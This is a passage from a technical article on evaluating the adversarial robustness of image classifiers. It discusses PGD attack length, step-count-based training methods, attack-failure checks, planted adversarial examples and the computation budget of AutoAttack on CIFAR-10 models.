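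| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 (%) | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

To trace the loss, the study ran one 20-step attack from a random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified pictures per model. The average loss of the two robust models rose in much the same way and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, while the ordinary model's loss rose much faster. Because the two robust models' scores differ by almost 60 points at ε = 0.2, the study concludes that loss curves can't distinguish models of different robustness.

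The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, though, where the two models' accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so similar curves are to be expected. Showing that models with similar loss curves can differ in robustness would require comparing the curves at ε = 0.2, which the study recorded but doesn't show.

It also found that the number of steps to failure separates the models best. The ordinary model misclassified most pictures after the first update. The model trained at ε = 0.1 misclassified some early but kept classifying others correctly for many steps, and the model trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many correctly when the attack ended.

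The described difference between the two robust models is puzzling. At ε = 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified pictures survived on one model and 89% on the other, even with three restarts, so both distributions should consist mainly of pictures that survived. The study does not report the counts needed to resolve this.

The late failures on the model trained at ε = 0.1 could mean that training slowed the attack for some pictures, or they could also come from the random starts, which can leave a pixel eight steps from where it needs to be. Doldo and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the original picture.

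The gradients are a better hint that training can make the attack's path less direct. At the start of each run, the average cosine similarity between consecutive gradients was 0.76 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the model trained at ε = 0.2. Gradients that change direction between steps can weaken PGD, so the 68.24% for the ε = 0.2 model may be too high. The study used no other attack and tested only one small network design on one simple dataset.

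### Counting steps during training

Some training methods use the number of steps as a measure of how close each picture is to the boundary. Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses it to decide when to stop the attack. Standard adversarial training runs a fixed number of PGD steps on every picture, but the friendly version stops as soon as the model misclassifies it, or a few steps later. The model therefore trains on examples just past the boundary instead of the worst ones the attack can find. According to *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, this improves clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness.

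The geometry-aware method itself uses the count to set each picture's weight in training. It writes κ for the least number of PGD steps that produce a misclassified picture and treats κ × α as the distance to the boundary. One of its weight functions is

w = ½ · (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))),

where K is the number of steps in the training attack and λ is a setting that raises or lowers the weights. With K = 10 and λ = 0, a picture that falls after three steps has a weight of 0.98 and one that falls after seven has a weight of 0.02. The first therefore counts about 55 times as much in training. The reasoning is that a network with limited capacity should spend it on pictures near the boundary. As training went on, the number of pictures that took many steps to break grew and the number that fell easily shrank, so training did change step counts, at least on the training set.

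By the distance bound, κ × α is never less than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two are equal if the attack goes straight there, but κ × α can be far too high if the attack wanders. The method's published algorithm adds another distortion, because it counts every point along the run that the model still classifies correctly, including points after the first success. On the toy picture from the first section, with steps of 3 and K = 10, the first success comes after three updates. The attack then moves in and out of the region where the model is wrong, so the algorithm counts six, which lowers the weight from 0.98 to 0.12.

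*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the number of steps needed to break an input depends on the attack. On one input, the loss under plain PGD had almost stopped rising by step 14, and the attack still hadn't succeeded after 50 steps. A variant with momentum and a line search, which chooses the length of each step by trying several, broke the same input at about step 15. The step count under plain PGD therefore ranks this input among the safest, even though the variant breaks it easily.

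They also objected that the count takes only a few values. With a limit of 10 steps, a picture that is first misclassified on the last step gets the same count as one that is never misclassified, and both get almost no weight. On CIFAR-10, the group with a count of 10 still contained some pictures that were easy to attack.

Wang and colleagues believe that these errors damaged the trained model. The geometry-aware model was more robust than a standard adversarially trained one under a 100-step PGD attack, but much less robust under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. Misjudged distances could cause this, since training would give too little weight to images that only look safe under plain PGD, but so could gradient masking, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two.

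Their replacement is the probability of the true class minus the largest probability of any other class. It changes smoothly and doesn't require counting steps, and they report better results when they weight pictures with it. But it doesn't measure distance to the boundary either. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 10 raises this margin from 0.82 to almost exactly 1 at the original picture, without moving the boundary.

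### Training against a single step

Training a model against a single-step attack can make it resist one-step attacks but not attacks with several steps. Adversarial training then does increase the number of steps an attacker needs, but only from one to a handful.

Developers have a strong reason to train with a single-step attack, because it needs only two gradient computations for each training picture, while a 10-step attack needs about 11 (10 for the attack and one to update the model). In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method. With a large ε, the networks had no robustness against PGD, because a one-step attack produces a very restricted set of examples and the networks learned to handle only those. With a small ε, where one-step examples are often close to the ones PGD finds, the training works reasonably well.

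On the toy picture, a single step of size 8 ends at a corner that the model still classifies correctly. Training a network only on such corners does not teach it to classify the rest of the ball correctly.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied the number of steps in the training attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They then tested every model with the same strong set of attacks, which used 100 or 200 steps per run and several restarts. The last column shows results for models that also trained on 500,000 extra unlabeled images.

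| Training steps | Step size (levels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy with extra data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 5 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 57.93 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 58.87 |

Without extra data, training with two attack steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by 14 points. Training with 16 steps, which takes eight times as much computation for the attack as two, added only another 3.6. Models trained on 10 steps still classified about half of the pictures correctly under attacks of 100 or 200 steps, so they had not merely learned to resist the attack they trained on. Training on 16 steps instead of 10 made little difference.

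The single-step model kept 33% accuracy here, whereas Mądry and colleagues' networks kept none. Gowal and colleagues saved the version of each model that did best on held-out images under a 40-step attack, so they may have saved the single-step model before it collapsed. They warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces models with masked gradients unless the developer takes special care, and they cite Wong and colleagues, who trained robust models with single-step attacks.

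Training with enough attack steps doesn't rule out gradient masking. In the same study, a model trained against an attack with the margin loss classified 54.7% of pictures correctly under a 40-step attack and 48.8% under the stronger set of attacks. The model trained with cross-entropy scored 53.9% and 50.8%, so an evaluator who ran only the 40-step attack would have picked the less robust model.

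### Why robustness is not like a longer key

One could think of robustness as a work factor, which in cryptography is the amount of computation needed to break a cipher. If an attacker can only break a cipher by trying every key, a key of k bits takes up to 2ᵏ trials. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the key's owner. A defence that worked this way would leave every input breakable in principle, but breaking any one of them would take too much computation to be practical.

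*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) measures the work of attacking a neural network in gradient computations. For photographs on which an attack can succeed, adversarial training adds almost no work, since the median is three steps with or without it.

An attacker who can choose among pictures has to work a little harder against an adversarially trained model, because some attempts fail. On ConvNeXt-L, about one in four correctly classified pictures is breakable. If the attacker gives up on each picture after 10 steps, and nearly all the breakable ones can be broken by then, the first success takes about 35 gradient computations on average. That is about 12 times the three needed on the undefended model, equivalent to adding three and a half bits to an encryption key.

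A defender also gains less protection from a larger network than a cipher's owner gains from a longer key. Adding a few bits to a key makes every message far harder for an attacker to read, but when Gowal and colleagues made their network about five times larger, from 36 million to 186 million parameters, robust accuracy rose only from 50.8% to 52.9%.

Mądry and colleagues made a more careful comparison with modern cryptography, which assumes an adversary with limited computing power. They proposed assuming an adversary that uses only gradients, because they expected no such adversary to do much better than PGD. But a cipher is considered secure only if the assumed adversary has a negligible chance of success. PGD, which uses only gradients, made their robust CIFAR-10 model misclassify almost half of the images it had classified correctly.

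Adversarial training can also move the decision boundary out of the ball, and then no amount of computation will find an adversarial example, because none exists. A longer key only delays an attacker, since a search through all the keys eventually finds the right one.

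## How can an evaluator tell that an attack has run long enough?

An evaluator can prove that an attack was too short by running a longer one that fools the network on more images, but no run can prove that an attack was long enough, because one that has stopped making progress may be stuck. So evaluators also vary the starting points and the loss, and try attacks that use no gradients. Since 2021, researchers have released tests of the attack itself, and many published evaluations fail them.

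### More iterations

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to plot attack success against iterations for at least a few inputs. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ε = 8/255 and steps of one pixel level, they expect gradient attacks to level off within 100 to 1,000 iterations. The number grows with ε and shrinks as the steps get larger, so an attack with steps of two levels should need about half as many.

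A hundred steps of one level each can move a pixel across the ball six times, which is more than enough for most of the models in the earlier sections. But the guidelines cite a 2018 study by Qian and Wegman in which a gradient attack needed a million iterations.

The guidelines also recommend running the attack for twice as many iterations to see whether it breaks more pictures. With plain PGD, a single run of 2N steps is enough, because the evaluator can record the step at which each picture first breaks and compare the number broken by step N with the number broken by step 2N. Auto-PGD needs two separate runs, because its checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations.

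A few images are enough to spot an attack that stopped far too early, but not one that stopped slightly too early. Suppose running the attack twice as long would fool the network on another 1% of the test images. A check on 10 images would reveal this only about 10% of the time, while a check on 1,000 almost certainly would.

The developers of a 2019 defence that combined several networks, trained to differ from one another, tested it with 10 steps of PGD, which the doubling test should show to be too few. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated that attack on 100 pictures and measured a robust accuracy of 48%, but with 100 steps it was 0%. The original attack used steps of 0.003 with ε = 0.031, so its ten steps added up to 0.030, slightly less than ε.

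The doubling test doesn't detect a stuck attack, such as the long PGD run on the model trained with adversarial weight perturbation.

### More starts, another loss and no gradients

Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points have worked well in earlier studies, but 10 can still miss images that the attack breaks only on occasional runs.

If a new loss causes the model to misclassify more images with the same number of steps, the earlier plateau was a limit of the attack, not of the model. The guidelines also suggest trying both targeted and untargeted attacks.

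An evaluator can check whether the gradients are misleading by running an attack that doesn't use them. Square Attack changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that improve its loss. A gradient attack has more information, so it should nearly always do better, and under the guidelines very few pictures should survive it and fall to a gradient-free attack. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests under the maximum norm, Square Attack beat the targeted version of Auto-PGD on only one of 30 CIFAR models, the k-winners-take-all network with its abrupt jumps. On MNIST it won on eight of nine models and tied on the other, so gradient attacks of this length miss adversarial examples there even on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

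A weak result from a gradient-free attack is less informative because these attacks can need over 100,000 queries per image, and Carlini and colleagues warn that they do badly on randomised models.

The guidelines also list simple checks for a broken attack. An attack with many steps should fool the model on more pictures than an attack with one step. Rajhans and Khawarev's PGD failed this check because its steps were too small. A larger ε should never fool the model on fewer pictures. With ε = 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, an attack can turn every picture into the same solid grey, so no model can do better than random guessing.

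### Warning signs inside a run

Pintor and colleagues turned such advice into six automatic checks.

| Warning sign | How the check detects it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Attack the logits, or replace the faulty layer when computing gradients |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the picture | Average the gradient over many points |
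| Discarded success | The last point of the run is not adversarial but an earlier one is | Return the best point |
| Unfinished climb | The best loss so far moved by at least 1% of its total range in the last 10 steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong model attacked | The result fools a simplified copy but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unlimited attack fails | With no limit on the change, the attack still fails on at least one of 10 pictures | Change the loss |

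Checking whether the loss is still rising when the attack stops is the only direct test of whether the run was long enough. It needs no extra iterations, unlike the doubling test, and it can show that a run was too short before any more images are misclassified.

The check uses a fixed window of 10 steps, so its result depends on the length of the run. In a 10-step run the window covers every step, so any attack that raised the loss fails the check. In a 1,000-step run, a loss that climbed at a constant rate would move by exactly 1% of its range in the last 10 steps, and in a longer run it would pass the check while still climbing. A window of, say, a tenth of the run would avoid both problems.

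An attack whose loss never moves would also pass the climb check and a doubling test. Pintor and colleagues attacked a network trained by defensive distillation, which makes the softmax output so extreme that gradients vanish. Robust accuracy was still 95% after fifty steps. The gradient check detected the problem, and attacking the logits lowered robust accuracy to 1%.

Against a defence that randomly transforms each picture, the original attack reached an adversarial example and then discarded it on 33 of the 100 pictures. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries.

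Pintor and colleagues chose most of their test cases because other researchers had already shown the evaluations to be wrong, so the results show that the checks detect known faults. How often the checks raise false alarms is less clear. The check that runs an attack with no limit on perturbation size also flagged six models with published robustness figures, including the Wide ResNet that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabeled data. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed on four of 10 pictures for that model, and Pintor and colleagues call the evaluation unreliable. But their Auto-PGD runs at ε = 8/255 left 59% and 55% accuracy on 100 pictures, which fits the 59.53% that a much larger set of attacks left on the full test set. An attack that can get stuck when perturbations are unlimited may still work well inside a small ball.

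The result may also depend on how the evaluator sets up the unlimited attack. In *AttackBench*, a 2025 comparison of 102 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues let Auto-PGD search for a perturbation budget at which it succeeded, and it found an adversarial example for every picture on all five of their CIFAR-10 models.

### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far rely on indirect signs. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The evaluator deliberately puts an adversarial example in the ball and checks whether the attack finds it.

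For each test picture, the evaluator keeps every layer of the network except the last and trains a new last layer to output 0 for random points well inside the epsilon-ball and 1 for random points on its boundary. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each of these boundary points is an adversarial example for the new classifier, because it lies within the perturbation budget and its label differs from that of the original picture. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this classifier with the same settings. If the attack misses these adversarial examples, its failure to find any on the real model can't support a claim that the real model has none.

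Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences and required a success rate of 95%. Eleven evaluations failed, including those of the only two defences that other researchers had not already broken. On a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example for 4% of pictures, because a coding error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann's group fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the extra steps mattered.

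The other evaluation tested a defence with a detector that rejects suspicious images. The attack did not take the detector into account. A new attack that did so lowered the robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved pictures away from the model's predicted label rather than from the true label, so on some misclassified pictures it corrected the model's mistake. The test can't reveal this error because the planted classifier always labels the original picture correctly. For the other defence, the test was too easy because random points landed in the planted region on more than 75% of pictures.

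An attack can be useful even if it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks still scored below 95%, but they broke the defences they targeted badly enough to show that those defences weren't robust.

The evaluator also controls how hard the test is, for example by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted points. On one defence, robust accuracy had been 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under an attack called FAB. As the test got harder, the success rates of PGD and Auto-PGD fell while FAB's stayed at 100%, so the test correctly identified FAB as the strongest of the three. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack passes. Easing the test makes a pass easier to reach, so the score means little unless it is compared with the success rate of a random search that tries as many points as the attack takes steps.

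### AutoAttack's fixed budget

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack removes most of the evaluator's choices. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each one receives only the pictures that survived the earlier ones. A picture counts as robust if it survives all four.

| Attack | Budget per picture | Passes through the network per surviving picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
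| Auto-PGD with a targeted loss | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| FAB with target classes | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the model wrong, instead of the highest loss inside the ball. At each iteration it treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε. The table's figure for FAB, about three passes per iteration, is calculated from pass counts measured in 2025.

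In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The drop was about three points for many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The Wide ResNet with extra data went from 62.5% to 59.53%, the model of Mądry and colleagues from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%.

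A three-point drop means the original evaluation missed adversarial examples for about 300 of 10,000 images. On the Wide ResNet, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy accounts for 0.8 points of the drop, and changing the loss and target classes accounts for nearly all the rest.

The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, who had evaluated it with a variant of PGD using 200 steps and 180 restarts. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images. Their attack takes up to 36,000 gradient steps for each surviving image, compared with 1,900 iterations for the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack. A very large number of restarts can therefore give nearly the same result as a varied set of shorter attacks, but it takes many times the computation. The agreement is also decent evidence that the figure is accurate, because the two evaluations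 searched in different ways.

Only a proof can put an upper limit on the number of adversarial examples an attack has missed. One MNIST model in the 2020 tests has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its developers had measured 96.38% with their own attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The true figure is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 10,000 digits. Such guarantees are rarely available, because most methods of proving them work only on networks designed for the purpose.

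Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and later attacks have found slightly lower figures on many models.

### What each part of AutoAttack adds

*Less is More?*, a 2025 ablation study by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, measured what each attack in AutoAttack contributes. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255 and counted every forward and backward pass. The table shows results for two of their four models after each stage. The sparse ResNet-18 relies on masked gradients.

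| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained ResNet-18: robust accuracy (%) | Passes per picture | Sparse ResNet-18: robust accuracy (%) | Passes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 61.2 | 186 | 35.7 | 142 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted | 58.6 | 1,260 | 24.4 | 629 |
| + FAB | 58.6 | 2,859 | 24.4 | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 58.6 | 5,792 | 13.5 | 1,818 |

On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the passes and broke no images. On the other two adversarially trained models, they broke one image in total. Random starting points and averaged gradients also made almost no difference. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two Auto-PGD attacks account for nearly all the successful attacks on such models.

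A sample of 1,000 pictures is too small to detect effects of a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the 2020 results on full test sets suggest the same for CIFAR-10. Of the 10,000 test pictures, the other three attacks together broke one that targeted Auto-PGD had missed on the Wide ResNet trained with extra data, and 24 on the model of Mądry and colleagues.

Dropping Square Attack would still be a mistake, because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which models mask their gradients. On the sparse network, it broke 109 of the 244 pictures that had survived every other attack. Trying it on 10 of those survivors would almost certainly have revealed this, since at a 45% success rate the chance that it fails on all 10 is about 0.3%.

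### Counting passes instead of iterations

The number of iterations is a poor measure of computation because attacks differ in how many passes each iteration takes. As the table of AutoAttack's components shows, an iteration takes one pass in Square Attack, two in Auto-PGD and about three in FAB. Implementations of the same attack also differ. AttackBench measured an average of 269 forward passes and 1,341 backward passes per picture for one library's version of the DeepFool attack.

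AttackBench wraps the model in a counter that records every forward and backward pass, however the attack is written. It stops each attack after 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps of PGD, and keeps the best adversarial example found by then.

Cinà and colleagues score each attack by comparing the size of its successful perturbations with the smallest that any tested attack found, so an attack that always matches the smallest scores 100%. On CIFAR-10, with size measured as the total change over all pixels, Auto-PGD's original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored 26%. The main difference they found is that ART runs five random starts by default and the original runs one. The five starts used up the allowed passes through the network before the attack could try smaller perturbations. Under the maximum norm, the gap was smaller, 97.5% against 77.5%.

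Forward and backward passes take different amounts of time, so counting them equally slightly favours gradient attacks. Judging by the running times from Melis and colleagues, a backward pass took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as a forward pass on their three adversarially trained models. Reporting the two counts separately lets readers apply their own weights.

### A worked budget for 10,000 pictures

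The Wide ResNet with extra data is a good example because several groups attacked it at ε = 8/255. It classifies 8,969 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The other 1,031 already count as errors, so the evaluator needn't attack them.

- **20 steps of PGD.** About 6,310 pictures survive and use all 20 steps. The others break after about three steps each if the attack stops at the first success. The total is about 134,000 steps, or 0.27 million passes.
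- **1,000 steps of PGD.** The 6,201 survivors use 1,000 steps each. Doldo and colleagues counted 6.21 million steps in all, or 12.4 million passes. Stopping runs that repeat themselves cuts this to 6.7 million.
- **AutoAttack.** Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes up to 200 passes on each of the 8,969 pictures, and the targeted version up to 1,800 on each of the 6,174 that survive. FAB and Square Attack then take about 7,700 on each of the roughly 5,950 still left. The total is about 59 million passes.

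The last column estimates the running time from the speeds that Melis and colleagues measured for another Wide ResNet on a single graphics card.

| Evaluation | Passes (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.27 | 63.1 | 2 minutes |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 12.4 | 62.0 | 80 minutes |
| The two Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack | 12.9 | 59.5 | 83 minutes |
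| All of AutoAttack | 59 | 59.53 | 6 hours |

The 1,000-step run and the two Auto-PGD attacks use almost the same amount of computation, but the Auto-PGD attacks break about 250 more pictures. The 1,000-step run would still have passed the doubling test.

An evaluator with an hour and a half could run the two Auto-PGD attacks on the whole test set, then try Square Attack on 100 of the survivors, which takes another three minutes. If Square Attack breaks none of the 100, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would break fewer than 3% of all the survivors, lowering robust accuracy by less than about 1.8 points. If it breaks several, the gradients are probably misleading, and running it on all the survivors is worth the time.

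Attacking only 1,000 images cuts the computation for each attack to a tenth, but it adds a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, nearly as large as the gap between the results of the 20-step attack and AutoAttack.

The main result for this model, measured on all 10,000 test pictures, would be a clean accuracy of 89.69% and a robust accuracy of at most 59.53% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A reader also needs the loss, the step schedule, the numbers of steps, restarts, and forward and backward passes, and whether the attack checked for success at every step. The curve of success against iterations shows whether the runs levelled off. If the evaluator used a planted example, the report should include the scores of that example and of the random search.

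As with restarts, the figure should combine all the attacks picture by picture, including early PGD runs the evaluator no longer considers important. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for an attack library, includes a function that combines attacks by keeping the example with the highest cross-entropy loss for each picture. The model can classify that example correctly even when it misclassifies another one, so an evaluator who measures accuracy on the kept examples may count a broken picture as robust.
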